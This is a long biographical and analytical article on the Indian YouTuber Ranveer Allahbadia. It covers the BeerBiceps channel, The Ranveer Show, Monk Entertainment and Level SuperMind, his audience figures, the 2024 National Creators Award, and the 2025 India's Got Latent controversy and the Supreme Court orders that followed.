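# Ranveer Allahbadia: from the BeerBiceps YouTube channel to The Ranveer Show

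## Who is Ranveer Allahbadia, and how did BeerBiceps begin?

Ranveer Allahbadia (born June 1993) is an Indian YouTuber, podcaster and entrepreneur from Mumbai. He started BeerBiceps, a YouTube channel about exercise and diet, in 2015. The name became his nickname, and his media company now trades under it. He later moved into men's fashion, self-improvement and business, and is now best known for The Ranveer Show, a long-form interview podcast in English and Hindi. He also founded Monk Entertainment (Monk-E) with Viraj Sheth, his junior at college. The company manages online personalities and arranges their advertising work.

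Creators, as people in this line of work call themselves, make a living by publishing to an online audience. Their income comes partly from a share of the platform's advertising revenue and partly from companies that pay to have a product featured. A subscriber is an account that has signed up to a YouTube channel, and a follower is the equivalent on Instagram or Twitter. Signing up is free, and because both words refer to accounts, a total can count the same person more than once. Business Insider India's *Ranveer Allahbadia on finding his true calling, learning from his mistakes* (2021) put him at more than six million YouTube subscribers across three channels in June 2021. Seven months later, *When Beer & Biceps Make Ran-Veer Run* (Ghosh, 2022) gave 3.73 million. The lower figure almost certainly covers only his main channel, while the higher one counts anyone subscribed to all three channels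 three times.

### Family, college and weight

Allahbadia's parents are both doctors, according to a profile on the entertainment site BollywoodShaadis, *Who Is Influencer Ranveer Allahbadia?* In *Ranveer Allahbadia*, the autobiography on his company's BeerBiceps website, he writes that he knew he did not want to follow his family into medicine, and that engineering seemed the next best option. He took a B.E. in electronics and telecommunication engineering at D.J. Sanghvi College in Mumbai, according to BeerBiceps' *Frequently asked questions*.

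Allahbadia writes that he was overweight as a teenager and that other children bullied him until he lost the confidence he had as a small boy. His mother encouraged him to take up judo, and he won a few competitions. By the time he reached engineering college, he was exercising seriously, and some of his teachers looked down on him for being muscular. He then went through a bad period of partying every day, which ended when he failed a subject and had to tell his mother, a moment he calls a wake-up call. His grades recovered, and a few internships persuaded him that he wanted to start something of his own.

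Other accounts are darker. According to the BollywoodShaadis profile, he had several operations by the age of 16, started drinking at 17, drank heavily through his degree and fell into depression. The profile gives his health and the depression as his reasons for starting the channel. He has spoken about the depression himself, at least indirectly. In *Ranveer Allahbadia on cracking the code of social media influencing* (Bhattacharya, 2020), he describes telling Arnold Schwarzenegger that the actor's speeches had helped him out of "dark places". *Making money on Fitness and Youtube* (Subramanian, 2017), an early profile, summarises a podcast interview in which he recalled a life of one more beer and one more cheesecake, with no clear goal. He had wanted to be a film director, then a chef, and fitness began as an escape.

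These versions differ slightly. In his own written account, Allahbadia was overweight at school, and his collapse at college came when he was already fit. Retellings tend to merge the two periods into a story about an overweight, unhappy student who gets in shape and starts a YouTube channel. He may have encouraged this, since the 2017 interview already mixes the beer with the weight. The evidence for the weight, the drinking and the turnaround is his own word, and none of these accounts quotes a doctor, teacher or classmate.

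Know Your Meme's *BeerBiceps*, an entry in an encyclopaedia of internet culture that accepts user submissions, records complaints on Indian Reddit forums that Allahbadia misrepresents his wealth and background in his motivational videos. It lists his school as Dhirubhai Ambani International School, a well-known private school in Mumbai. His own biography mentions his family of doctors but not the school.

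### December 2014 or August 2015?

Most accounts date the start of BeerBiceps to 2015. A 2019 interview with the Indian business site YourStory gives December 2014 instead.

The best evidence that BeerBiceps began in 2015 is a video called "The Introduction | BeerBiceps", which Know Your Meme lists as Allahbadia's first upload, posted on 15 August 2015. In it, he talked about his own fitness history and presented the channel as fitness advice made for India. The Know Your Meme entry wrongly expands his B.E. as "Bachelor of Education", but anyone can check the upload date on YouTube. Creators can delete or hide old videos, so the channel may have started earlier. A 2014 start seems unlikely, though, because few people post an introduction eight months after starting a channel.

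His age supports the same conclusion. The BeerBiceps question page says he started at 22 and was born on 1 June 1993, so if both are right, he started no earlier than June 2015. MissMalini, an entertainment site, wrote in August 2020 that he had made the decision exactly five years earlier, as a 22-year-old engineering graduate. Singal's *People Don't Take Influencers Seriously, Especially in the Startup World*, from September 2019, puts the start "nearly four years back", which is a month or two late for the August video but much closer to it than to the previous December.

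December 2014 could be when Allahbadia had the idea for the channel, registered an account, or began work on the fitness business that the channel was supposed to promote, but these are guesses. He was 21 at the time and, if he graduated in 2015 as BollywoodShaadis reports, still a student. One other piece of evidence for 2014 is weak. Bhattacharya said he had begun uploading fitness videos that year while asking whether he had expected to come so far, and he answered that question without correcting the date. August 2015 is the best date for the public channel, though preparation may have begun earlier.

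### From marketing tool to business

In a January 2022 Entrepreneur India article by Ghosh, Allahbadia said he had never planned to become a creator. He wanted to run a startup, and in 2015 videos seemed like a good way to market one. The startup was a fitness app that, according to his own biography, he decided to launch after finishing his degree. He began promoting it on someone's advice, and the promotion became the channel. In Exhibit magazine's *Ranveer Allahbadia* (2021), he also said the fitness business came before the social media page.

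Profiles often give a simpler motive. The Free Press Journal's *Arnold Schwarzenegger has been a huge source of inspiration to my life* and exchange4media's *National Creators Award* (2024) both say he started the channel to document his own fitness. He also told Ghosh that he had noticed a serious lack of good fitness content on the Indian internet. MissMalini's article, which retells lessons he drew from his first five years, says he set out wanting popularity and wealth. These motives are compatible, and he had a fitness app to sell, which would have made fitness a natural first subject.

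The app in Allahbadia's startup story was real, though there is reason to ask whether he settled on the story later. Subramanian's 2017 profile doesn't mention a startup, and by 2021 and 2022 Allahbadia owned companies and had an interest in sounding like a founder from the beginning. However, Know Your Meme records an unsuccessful fitness app on Google Play in 2015, also called BeerBiceps, and says he invested in it briefly. That fits his version well, although "invested" suggests a smaller role than launching it. It is unclear why the app failed. He has separately described spending six months on a project that other people then took from him and that never took off, but MissMalini, which tells the story, does not identify the project.

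With the app gone, he had only the channel left, and it did not pay much at first. According to Subramanian, in July 2017 he was working full-time as a weight-loss and strength coach, and his clients included Tanmay Bhat of the comedy group AIB, who had lost more than 100 kilograms under his guidance.

Allahbadia's first brand deal came from an energy drink and was worth 7,000 rupees. He kept about 5,600 and Sheth, by then his manager, got 1,400. "It was a huge deal for us back then", he told Business Insider India. They were selling the likes on their Instagram posts, which drew between 500 and 1,000. He gave no date for the deal, but it probably happened in 2016 or 2017, since Sheth was already his manager. According to Allahbadia's biography, the two reconnected after he had worked on the channel for a year or two, and according to Singal's article of September 2019, Sheth had joined as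 manager two years earlier.

He concluded that he could grow a channel, earn money from it and, as he put it to Ghosh, "treat it like a startup". He says only that this happened "eventually", but it must have been between the app in 2015 and the founding of Monk-E in 2018, when he and Sheth began selling to other creators what they had learned from BeerBiceps. Treating the channel as a company meant watching demand, and he described reading the comments to find out what viewers wanted next and studying the channel's numbers intensely. By 2022 he had a team to run the channel and think up ideas.

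The early production was much more makeshift. He filmed workouts at a gym in Wadala, a district of Mumbai, at around two in the afternoon, when it was quiet. He told an interviewer that the trainers eventually banned him because they were jealous of his growing popularity. DNA India's *Popular YouTuber Ranveer Allahbadia aka BeerBiceps reveals he was banned* repeats this story without the trainers' side. In 2021, he said that people around him had also pressed him to change careers until about 2018 or 2019. He claims that some of the criticism was useful, because when people asked what he had to offer besides motivational videos, he took it as a push to start a business.

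### From workouts to clothes and careers

The name BeerBiceps only makes sense for a fitness channel. Allahbadia told Business Insider India that other channels at the time preached hard discipline, and he wanted to tell people that they could party and stay fit. "Beer" stood for partying. Viewers then started calling him BeerBiceps. He told Bhattacharya in 2020 that he had wanted to change the name over the years but couldn't, because people associated him with it. By then the channel also had videos about etiquette and meditation.

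He told Exhibit that he made only fitness videos for two years, then moved on to grooming, clothes and communication, which he had been learning about in his own life. Mental health and careers followed, and by early 2021 he was concentrating on entrepreneurship and decision-making. The biography on his website, however, lists both cooking and fitness as his first subjects.

The few known video dates roughly match his account. Know Your Meme dates his first vlog to 10 December 2016. "How To Dress Well For Indian Men" followed on 2 May 2017, a little over twenty months after the introduction video, so the fitness-only period was somewhat shorter than he remembers. By December 2022 the clothing video had more than 7.8 million views, about thirty times as many as the introduction, which told the story of how he got fit and had about 260,000. These totals built up over years, so they don't show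 how either video did in its first month.

He has given two different reasons for the change. He told Exhibit that his subjects follow his personal life, so he teaches whatever he has just learned. He gave Business Insider India a commercial reason. Before he started, he was advised that Indians like masala, the mixture of romance, comedy, action and song in popular Hindi films. He thought that a varied channel, like a film that has everything, would do better than a niche one because viewers get bored with one kind of video. The commercial reason better explains the range of his videos, though the personal one may explain the order of their subjects.

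Allahbadia's move into fashion won him an award from Cosmopolitan India in 2019. His company's website, BeerBiceps, lists it as "Popular Choice Best Fashion Blogger", which suggests that readers, not a jury, chose the winner. The exact title comes from the company's list, which gives no year, and Cosmopolitan India's *A recap of the previous standout winners* (2026) covers fashion winners only from 2022 onwards. The award was unusual for a weight-loss coach, and he was still known for fitness. In September 2019, Singal introduced him as one of the most followed fitness gurus in India.

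The channel's growth in its first five years is hard to measure because few dated subscriber counts survive from that period. Bhattacharya gave a count of 2.02 million in August 2020, around the channel's fifth anniversary. That audience was large but not rare in India, where more than 1,200 channels had a million subscribers in 2019 and an average of two more creators passed that mark every day, according to Business Insider India. Ghosh gave a count of 3.73 million in January 2022, an increase of about 85 percent in seventeen months if both figures are for the same channel.

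By then fitness was one subject among many. In early 2021 he told Exhibit that he might turn next to emotional health and spirituality, and by June his topics included parallel universes.

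## How does The Ranveer Show work, and what businesses grew around it?

The Ranveer Show goes out as video on YouTube and as audio on listening apps. Allahbadia launched it in 2019, probably around the middle of the year. The audio platform Spotify signed the show in June 2021, and according to its announcement, carried by MediaNews4U, he had done two years of interviews by then. His guests in that time included Arnold Schwarzenegger, the tennis player Andre Agassi, the composer A. R. Rahman and the actor Priyanka Chopra.

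### One show in two languages

The Hindi edition is harder to date. It existed by January 2024, when *Influencer collaboration on YouTube* (Khan, Mukherjee and Pal, 2024) studied five YouTubers, including Allahbadia, who had interviewed politicians ahead of that year's general election. His Hindi interviews with Nitin Gadkari, a cabinet minister, and with Atishi and Raghav Chadha of the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) were on a channel under his own name. His English interviews, including one with the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, were on BeerBiceps, as was one in a mixture of both languages. He already had three channels in June 2021, so the Hindi edition could have started well before 2024.

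The choice of language seems to depend more on the guest than on the subject. Storyboard18's *India's most discussed podcasts of 2025 and the debates they triggered* describes the guests of both editions together, as people from politics, spirituality, business and defence commentary. The English feed has plenty of Hindu spirituality, a subject that might have been kept for Hindi.

The English and Hindi editions probably number their episodes separately. Between 18 April and 14 May 2025, the English feed on Audible, Amazon's audio service, ran from episode 486 to 493 without a gap. Hindi episodes were still coming out that year, and if they had used the same count, some of those numbers should be missing from the English feed.

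Ashraf (2025), in *Ranveer Allahbadia's Rise, Journalism's Demise*, put Allahbadia's output at four interviews a week. The English edition went from episode 336 on 1 September 2023 to episode 438 on 27 August 2024, almost exactly two a week. The combined rate would be four if the Hindi edition kept the same pace.

### What was exclusive about the Spotify deal?

Spotify said in June 2021 that The Ranveer Show would become exclusive to its platform, and that Allahbadia was the first independent Indian creator to get such a deal. BestMediaInfo's *Spotify signs deals with Ranveer Allahbadia, other local creators* (2021) reported that Spotify signed four more exclusive podcasts at the same time. Amarjit Batra, who ran Spotify in India, said the show was consistently in the platform's top podcast charts and could find new listeners deeper in the Indian market.

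"Exclusively" probably meant among audio services. Spotify didn't mention YouTube in its announcement, and by January 2024 the 2023 Jaishankar interview had 8.4 million views there. Either the deal never covered video or video was back on YouTube within two years. The audio exclusivity had ended by spring 2025, when the show was on Audible. Spotify didn't disclose the contract's price or length in the announcement.

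### Eight episodes from August 2023

Each episode has show notes, with a description followed by a list of timed chapters that let listeners skip to a subject. The notes usually open with links to Allahbadia's products. Links to the guest's social media accounts or books come next, followed by an introduction and a summary in Allahbadia's voice. The conversation tends to start two to four minutes in, after a teaser.

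MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Ranveer Show* lists eight English episodes from August 2023. Episode 330 is missing, so there were probably nine that month.

| Date | Guest | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Abhijit Chavda, physicist and commentator | Oppenheimer and the atom bomb | 53 min |
| 6 August | Palga Rinpoche, Buddhist teacher | Mantras and meditation | 1 h 24 min |
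| 8 August | Bhavesh Bhimanathani, yoga teacher | Tantric practice | 1 h 24 min |
| 15 August | Tehseen Poonawalla, political analyst | Nine years of BJP government | 1 h 54 min |
| 18 August | Dulquer Salmaan, film actor | Acting, style and marriage | 59 min |
| 22 August | Alok Sharma, neurosurgeon | The brain and stem cells | 2 h 1 min |
| 25 August | Rajarshi Nandy, writer on Hindu practice | Astrology | 2 h 23 min |
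| 29 August | Milinda Moragoda, Sri Lankan diplomat | Sri Lanka's economy | 1 h |

That is about twelve hours of talk in a month. The longest episode, on astrology, included an hour on just the nine *grahas*, the heavenly bodies of Indian astrology. Allahbadia presented himself as a beginner in the subject and called the episode a starting point "for you as well as for me".

The film episode was much lighter. Its "All about Acting" chapter lasted 45 seconds, while the one on Salmaan's married life lasted more than 18 minutes. Allahbadia wrote in the notes that they had talked like two brothers.

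Moragoda, a former cabinet minister, was representing Sri Lanka in India when he came on the show to explain Sri Lanka's economic collapse. The chapter on the crisis took about nine minutes, half as long as the one on tension between India and China. The episode then covered the reasons for the "negative PR" of the Rajapaksa family, who had been in power when the economy collapsed. Its title offered the "UNFILTERED Truth", though a serving diplomat is unlikely to speak so freely. The politics episode's labelling was also questionable. Its title promised the perspective of Congress, the main opposition party, on the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), but the notes called Poonawalla's opinions unbiased and centrist.

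Bhimanathani talked about tantra, a group of esoteric religious practices, and about past lives and the Aghoris, ascetics who worship Shiva. A viewer can take most of this as an account of his beliefs, but the neurosurgery episode includes medical claims. Sharma headed neurosurgery at a public hospital in Mumbai and directed a brain and spine institute. According to the notes, the conversation covered how stem cell therapy helps in "curing incurable diseases", and the episode had chapters on anti-ageing treatments and the sixth sense. Few stem cell treatments outside blood and immune disorders have strong evidence behind them.

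### Does he challenge his guests?

Chapter titles don't show whether Allahbadia pushed back, but Khan and colleagues studied his interviews with politicians and described his manner as "affective naivete". He comes across as a young man who knows little and wants to learn, so the politician can sound authoritative without insisting on it. He was formal and guarded with Jaishankar and with Smriti Irani, another minister, and more relaxed with Chadha, who is closer to his own age.

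The researchers also found that Allahbadia's questions differed by party. He asked BJP politicians what they liked about Prime Minister Narendra Modi or had learned from him, but his questions to Chadha about the AAP's leader, Arvind Kejriwal, were more critical. The comparison rests on a handful of interviews, but he clearly could ask harder questions.

Some of the BJP interviews began with a government proposal. Newslaundry's *No payment, no tender, just an opportunity* (2023) reported that MyGov, a government agency for public engagement, had approached the show that May and suggested having cabinet ministers as guests. The government paid for the team's travel and lodging in Delhi. Allahbadia and Viraj Sheth said they had received no fee, and they changed the label on the videos from "co-presented" to "collaboration" after a digital rights campaigner pointed it out. Sheth also said that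 the government had asked to see the final cut. He said the show offers this to all its guests as a courtesy, and that his team decides whether to accept their changes. Irani told the team she didn't need to see it.

Sheth promised in June 2023 that politicians from other parties would follow, and some did. Three of the eight politicians Khan and colleagues list for Allahbadia were from outside the BJP.

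Ashraf's complaint goes beyond politics. A journalist for more than 30 years, Ashraf argues that Allahbadia doesn't ask counter-questions or try to find out why guests say what they do, and that the result is public relations. For example, Allahbadia told Jaishankar that the minister and the cricketer Virat Kohli were the faces of young India. The article is angry, and Ashraf wrote it days after Allahbadia's remark on the online comedy show India's Got Latent had caused a national controversy. But the complaint was not new. In October 2023, Abby Philips, a liver specialist known online as TheLiverDoc, called Allahbadia "India's pseudoscience mascot" after a practitioner of Ayurveda, a traditional Indian medicine, claimed on the show to cure alopecia, a form of hair loss, by rubbing a leaf on it.

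Allahbadia responded by inviting Philips onto the show. According to Editorji's *TheLiverDoc calls BeerBiceps host 'pseudoscience mascot', accepts show invitation* (2023), Philips accepted, saying that the show had never spoken to real, practising surgeons or physicians. The claim was unfair, since Sharma had been on two months earlier. Philips did appear, as BeerBiceps' *Dr. Abby Philips on Liver Health, Alcoholism, Food Choices, Transplants & More* confirms, and came back for an episode of nearly an hour and a half on alcohol. This was a good response to criticism, and better than most creators manage, but it doesn't do much for someone who watched only the interview about the leaf.

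The most serious case is a May 2023 episode with J. Sai Deepak, a Supreme Court lawyer, which the fact-checking site Alt News criticised in an article that The Wire republished. Allahbadia asked Deepak to name three people who should leave India and never come back. Deepak named the historians Romila Thapar and Irfan Habib and the journalist Barkha Dutt, and Alt News reported that all three then faced abuse and threats online. Deepak also said that protesting farmers had pulled down the national flag in January 2021, a claim that several fact-checkers had already shown to be false. YouTube reviewed the video and found no breach of its rules. The usual complaint that Allahbadia is a passive interviewer doesn't fully cover this case, because the trouble started with his own question.

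Allahbadia defends himself by saying that he gives people information and lets them "form their own opinions". The News Minute's *'Nothing shady, no money'* quotes a statement in which he described the show as a platform for presenting successful people from different industries to its audience. Newslaundry's *Mantriji can now hop from one podcast to another* (2024), a satirical attack on soft political podcasts, says he called himself a "noob", or beginner, in his first round of political interviews. Smita Prakash of the news agency ANI told him that everyone wants him to take politicians to task, but "It's not your job as a podcaster."

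This kind of interview may let guests explain their worldview more fully because they aren't under attack, and two hours leaves room for detail that a television debate would cut. The odd questions help hold a young audience. Allahbadia's friend Zervaan Bunshah said in Curly Tales' *Ranveer Allahbadia thinks he is the most polarising YouTubers of India* that young viewers would leave if Allahbadia asked only serious questions.

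This works well for an actor's marriage or a yoga teacher's beliefs, but badly for a cure or a disputed event, because viewers can't judge a leaf remedy from the word of the man promoting it. Allahbadia could fix this without becoming a hostile interviewer, by asking what the evidence is or adding a correction to the notes. Titles that promise the truth make the problem worse, since they give viewers a conclusion before the guest speaks.

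### Monk Entertainment

Monk-E is the oldest of the three main businesses around the show. Most accounts date its founding to 2018, and India Web Fest's *Viraj Sheth* specifies January of that year, in a garage with a team of three. *9 Indians feature in Forbes 30 Under 30 APAC* (Mohan, 2022) gives 2017, perhaps because Sheth was already managing BeerBiceps by then.

Besides managing creators, the company produces videos and runs social media accounts for brands. Such agencies usually take a commission, much as Sheth did on the pair's first deal. By May 2022 Monk-E represented more than 80 influencers, and its clients included Puma, Skechers and Sony Music. The founders said its influencers reached 300 million viewers a month, a figure that probably counts many people more than once.

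That month, Forbes put Allahbadia and Sheth on its 30 Under 30 Asia list for Monk-E, not the podcast. The list had 300 people, and the two were in its media, marketing and advertising category.

Sheth is the agency's chief executive. In June 2023, Allahbadia told Newslaundry that he had stepped back from daily operations three years earlier and since then had only helped with strategy. The agency has carried on, and exchange4media's *Monk Entertainment* lists a "Talent Management Agency of the Year" award in April 2026.

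His title suggests a more hands-on role at his media company, BeerBiceps Media World, which lists him as founder and chief creative officer and Manish Pandey as co-founder and chief executive. BeerBiceps and Monk-E have not always been clearly separate. Allahbadia said the government had contacted "my unit, BeerBiceps" about the ministers, while Sheth said Monk-E had handled the production.

### Courses and a meditation app

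BeerBiceps SkillHouse sells aspiring creators courses in content creation, video editing and digital branding. The show has advertised courses called Podcasting 101, YouTube 101 and Designing For Clicks. The BeerBiceps Media World site calls Allahbadia a co-founder of SkillHouse but doesn't give him a management title there or name the other founder.

Allahbadia founded the meditation app Level SuperMind with Aayush Anand, an engineer, and Harshil Karia, who also founded the marketing agency Schbang. In Adgully's *Level Supermind is building a Nike for the mind* (2022), Karia said the app had more than 5,000 paying users. A subscription cost 129 rupees a month for people who paid by the year and 169 otherwise. This implies monthly revenue of roughly 650,000 to 850,000 rupees before app store fees, a modest business, though Karia said it was already cash flow positive. In an early test with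 about 500 users, around 35 percent said they would be very disappointed if the app disappeared, short of the founders' target of 45 percent. The app is now free to download with in-app purchases, and its page on Apple's App Store advertises more than 800 meditations.

Karia said Allahbadia had a very large following, "so he is marketing the product". Seven of the eight August 2023 podcast episodes link to the app in their notes, and the Oppenheimer one adds a code for a free week of the premium version. Some guests also became teachers on the app. The notes for Palga Rinpoche's episode link to his meditation series there, so a viewer who liked the interview could go straight to a subscription. By July 2024, Nandy also had a series on the app.

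The company could also track downloads by episode. In July and August 2024, the App Store links in the episode notes had numbered labels of the kind Apple lets developers use to count downloads from each advertisement. Episode 425 had Ranveer71, episode 426 had Ranveer73, and the number kept rising by two with each English episode. Hindi episodes may have used the even numbers, which would fit Ashraf's figure of four interviews a week. Karia did not say how many of the paying users came through Allahbadia.

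The show promotes SkillHouse in the same way, sometimes with a guest who suits the product. In The Ranveer Show's *KK Create X BeerBiceps Podcast* (2025), the documentary maker Kavya Karnatac spent almost eleven minutes on how to get titles and thumbnails right, and the notes linked to the YouTube 101 course and to Odoo, a business software company. The notes for the alcohol episode with Philips had a 40 percent discount code next to a link for SkillHouse's video editing course.

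Monk-E needs brands and creators as customers, so ordinary listeners are less useful to it. The podcast can offer the agency a well-known example of a creator who built a business, and regular contact with other creators who might want a manager.

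## How large is his audience, and how did the 2024 award and the 2025 controversy affect his standing?

The businesses around the show all depend on its audience, and published totals for that audience differ by millions. When Allahbadia won a National Creators Award in March 2024, *Meet Ranveer Allahbadia who bagged National Creators Award*, a profile by the news agency IANS, put his following at more than seven million subscribers on six YouTube channels. At about the same time, Storyboard18 counted 7 million on BeerBiceps and 7.31 million on his Hindi channel, or more than 14 million for those two channels alone. On an undated page of its website, BeerBiceps claims about 12 million across about seven channels.

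The IANS figure was probably more than two years old. The agency put the English channel at over 3 million, but Ghosh had already counted 3.73 million in January 2022. Business Insider India reported his total as more than 6 million in June 2021, so 7 million would fit the second half of 2021. IANS drew on Allahbadia's LinkedIn profile, which he may not have updated.

The 12 million figure is harder to date. The page lists Level SuperMind among his companies, which suggests 2022 or later, and his two main channels had passed that figure by March 2024.

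Storyboard18 also listed seven smaller channels. Most carry clips or highlights from the show, but the largest, RAAAZ, with 2.31 million subscribers, is a separate brand. The smallest, in Tamil, had fewer than 6,000. The nine channels together had almost 23 million subscribers, though many people must subscribe to both the full interviews and the clips. He also had 3.2 million followers on his personal Instagram account.

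When the controversy broke out in February 2025, Allahbadia's English channel, BeerBiceps, had about 8.3 million subscribers and his Hindi channel had 10.5 million, according to Outlook Business' *Ranveer Allahbadia Under Fire*. These are the most recent figures available. Over the previous eleven months, BeerBiceps had grown by 19 percent and the Hindi channel by about 44 percent.

| Source | Date of the count | Total | Channels |
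|---|---|---|---|
| IANS | Published March 2024, probably from 2021 | Over 7 million | Six |
| BeerBiceps | Undated, 2022 or later | About 12 million | About seven |
| Storyboard18 | March 2024 | 14.3 million | Two main channels |
| Storyboard18 | March 2024 | 22.9 million | All nine |
| Outlook Business | February 2025 | 18.8 million | Two main channels |

Raj Shamani, who hosts the business podcast Figuring Out, now has a larger channel than either of Allahbadia's two main channels was in early 2025. According to *He started a podcast to meet billionaires* (Sataua, 2026), Shamani's channel passed 22 million subscribers in November 2026, after gaining 8 million that year. It must have started 2026 with about 14 million, fewer than Allahbadia's two channels had together in early 2025. Allahbadia's Hindi channel would have had to more than double in under two years to match Shamani's.

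Part of the gap comes from how the two men organise their channels. Shamani's team adds audio tracks in other languages to its videos, so one channel can reach viewers who speak Hindi, English or Spanish. Allahbadia has separate channels for different languages, which makes each one look smaller and the combined total less reliable.

### The National Creators Award

Allahbadia won Disruptor of the Year for The Ranveer Show at the first National Creators Awards, which Prime Minister Modi presented in New Delhi on 8 March 2024. Storyboard18's *BeerBiceps aka Ranveer Allahbadia receives 'Disruptor of the Year' award* (2024) reported more than 150,000 nominations in 20 categories and about a million votes. The awards had 23 winners, including three international creators.

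The Prime Minister's Office overstated the public's role when it said the awards truly reflected the people's choice. A jury had the final decision under the rules, and a million votes over 20 categories is an average of about 50,000 each, very few next to the audiences of the biggest nominees. Creators could also nominate themselves in up to three categories. Storyboard18's partial list of nominees has Allahbadia under Best Storyteller but not Disruptor of the Year, though he may have been up for both.

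The official account, PMIndia's *PM acknowledges creators' contribution in nation-building*, gives no reason for Allahbadia's win. It says Modi suggested he make people aware of sleep deprivation and mentioned having slept only a few hours himself for the past several years. Modi also spoke about the benefits of Yog Nidra, a guided relaxation practice, and congratulated him. Storyboard18 reports that the two men also joked about aliens and yetis, and that Modi said he would have to be 50 years younger to be on Allahbadia's wavelength.

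The 2024 award came from a government whose ministers had appeared on his show the year before at the government's suggestion, so it is weak evidence of independent esteem. It did make him more respectable, which made his fall in 2025 a bigger story.

Hackers took over his YouTube channels in September 2024, and he had them back by the 27th. The attack did no obvious lasting damage, since both main channels had more subscribers in February 2025 than in March 2024.

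### The remark and the police cases

India's Got Latent was a YouTube talent show hosted by the stand-up comedian Samay Raina, and much of its appeal came from the judges' insults. It started in June 2024, and according to the BBC's *YouTuber's 'dirty' comments spark massive row in India*, each episode drew tens of millions of views.

As a guest judge in an episode the BBC dates to 9 February 2025, Allahbadia asked a contestant to choose between seeing his parents have sex daily for life and taking part a single time to end it. The Week (2025) reported that Raina asked aloud what had happened to Allahbadia. Allahbadia may not have come up with the question himself, because the host of an Australian comedy show, OG Crew's Truth or Drink, had asked an almost identical one without causing outrage.

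Allahbadia apologised the next day in a video on X. He said the comment "wasn't even funny", as quoted by Storyboard18, and added that comedy was not his forte, according to Metro Vaartha's *Outrage over influencer Ranveer Allahbadia's comment on parents and sex*. By then activists and politicians, including Devendra Fadnavis, the chief minister of Maharashtra, had criticised the remark. YouTube removed the episode and Raina took down all the other episodes. On 15 February Allahbadia apologised again and said he was scared because of death threats.

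The police were already involved. Lawyers in Mumbai had complained on 10 February, and Editorji dates a complaint in Guwahati, in the north-eastern state of Assam, to the same day. Both led to a first information report (FIR), the document Indian police use to open a criminal case. Police in Thane, near Mumbai, cited laws against obscenity, insulting a woman's modesty, promoting enmity between groups and outraging religious feelings. The last two have no obvious connection to a question about a man's parents.

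### The Supreme Court's orders

Allahbadia asked the Supreme Court of India to combine the cases so that he could defend himself in one place. On 18 February, in *Ranveer Gautam Allahabadia versus Union of India* (2025), two judges stayed his arrest in the Thane and Guwahati cases, and in a Jaipur case if one existed. They also barred any new FIR over the same episode.

In return, he had to cooperate with the police, go into questioning without a lawyer, hand over his passport, and stay in India unless the court gave him permission to leave. He and his associates also could not air any show, in audio or video, until further orders. This restriction covered only shows, so he could still write posts, though the BBC described it as a ban on posting to social media.

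The judges were much harsher in person. AP's *Outrage over Indian YouTuber Ranveer Allahbadia raises social media regulation concerns* quotes one as saying there was "something that is dirty in his mind".

The publishing ban lasted thirteen days. On 3 March the Supreme Court of India let The Ranveer Show resume, mainly because Allahbadia's side said that about 280 employees depended on it. He had to promise that the show would be suitable for viewers of any age and that no episode would touch on the cases. The first condition is demanding for a podcast that has covered tantra and alcohol. The judges also widened the case beyond his remark by asking the government to draft rules for online programmes.

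Getting his passport back took longer. The government's lawyer complained on 3 March that Allahbadia had not yet joined the Assam investigation, while his own lawyer said he had messaged the investigating officer on WhatsApp and got no reply. Police in Guwahati recorded his statement on 7 March, the day after he appeared before the National Commission for Women. On 1 April the Supreme Court of India noted both appearances but put off deciding whether to return his passport until the investigations were over.

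That came on 28 April, when both states said they had finished and the court allowed the passport's return. Supreme Court Observer's *Supreme Court grants permission to release Ranveer Allahbadia's passport* describes a disagreement at that hearing about combining the cases. His lawyer, Abhinav Chandrachud, argued that there had been one incident, in Mumbai, and that the prosecution should proceed where police had filed first. Justice Surya Kant replied that people from Assam would then have to travel to Maharashtra, and that each FIR included allegations specific to its state.

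The case then became less about him. A charity for people with spinal muscular atrophy, a rare genetic disorder, joined the case to object to jokes Raina had made about disabled people. At a hearing in August 2025, the judges discussed guidelines for online speech that should prevent similar controversies without prohibiting free expression, according to Supreme Court Observer. On 27 November the Supreme Court of India gave the information ministry four more weeks to publish a draft and set the next hearing for 29 January 2026. The police cases were still open, and according to ThePrint he and the other creators still wanted them combined. It is unclear whether the cases are still open.

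### Decency and free expression

The best argument against the remark is that children could see it. The journalist Neelesh Misra pointed out that the makers had not marked the episode as adult content, so YouTube's algorithm could have shown it to a child. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta made the same point in court in November, saying that technically skilled children of ten or younger watch such material. Inc42's *The Ranveer Allahbadia Row* reports that Vijaya Rahatkar, chair of the National Commission for Women, asked the information technology minister for a law covering social media and streaming platforms.

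Few people defended the joke itself. The judges observed that even Allahbadia's lawyer could not defend the words, according to Verdictum's legal news report *There Is Nothing Like A Fundamental Right On A Platter*. Justice Kant said that fundamental rights come with duties.

Crude jokes were common in Indian comedy, but most comedians did not end up before the Supreme Court. An article in The Wire compares the episode with a sexually explicit 2015 roast by the comedy group AIB. It suggests that the difference was Allahbadia's influence and his brand, since people came to him for self-improvement and philosophy. That explains the anger well, but not why police in two states needed to investigate.

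Saket Gokhale, an opposition member of parliament, told people to criticise crass content if it offended them but not to let the state lock anyone up for it. Apar Gupta, who founded the digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, told the BBC that the state seemed to be making an example of Allahbadia. Newsreel Asia's *Is the Targeting of Ranveer Allahbadia, Samay Raina a Prelude to Censorship?* (2025) summarises an article in which Gupta argued that the government might be using the row to push for stricter control of digital media. The year before, the government had proposed a broadcasting law that would have applied to YouTubers, so his suspicion was reasonable, though the timing does not prove that the government was using the row this way.

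The court's publishing ban is the hardest part to defend. Supreme Court Observer's *Gag orders and the Ranveer Allahbadia case* calls it prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs. In 2022 a bench of the same court that included Justice Kant refused to stop Mohammed Zubair from tweeting while on bail, because gag orders have a "chilling effect" on free speech. Zubair co-founded Alt News, the fact-checking site that had criticised Allahbadia's interview with J. Sai Deepak.

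The constitutional lawyer Gautam Bhatia (2025) raised a different objection in the Hindustan Times, arguing that judges should test laws restricting speech against the constitution rather than encourage the government to write them.

The remark deserved criticism, and an age restriction would have dealt with the complaint about children. Kant himself recommended warnings and parental controls in November, according to Supreme Court Observer. Stopping a separate interview show did nothing to protect children from a comedy episode that YouTube had already removed, and it had no obvious benefit for the police.

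### Guests, sponsors and staff

On 10 February, the day after the remark, the singer B Praak cancelled an appearance on the podcast. Storyboard18 reported the cancellation and said people were using hashtags to urge others to unfollow Allahbadia. Without later subscriber counts, we cannot tell how many did.

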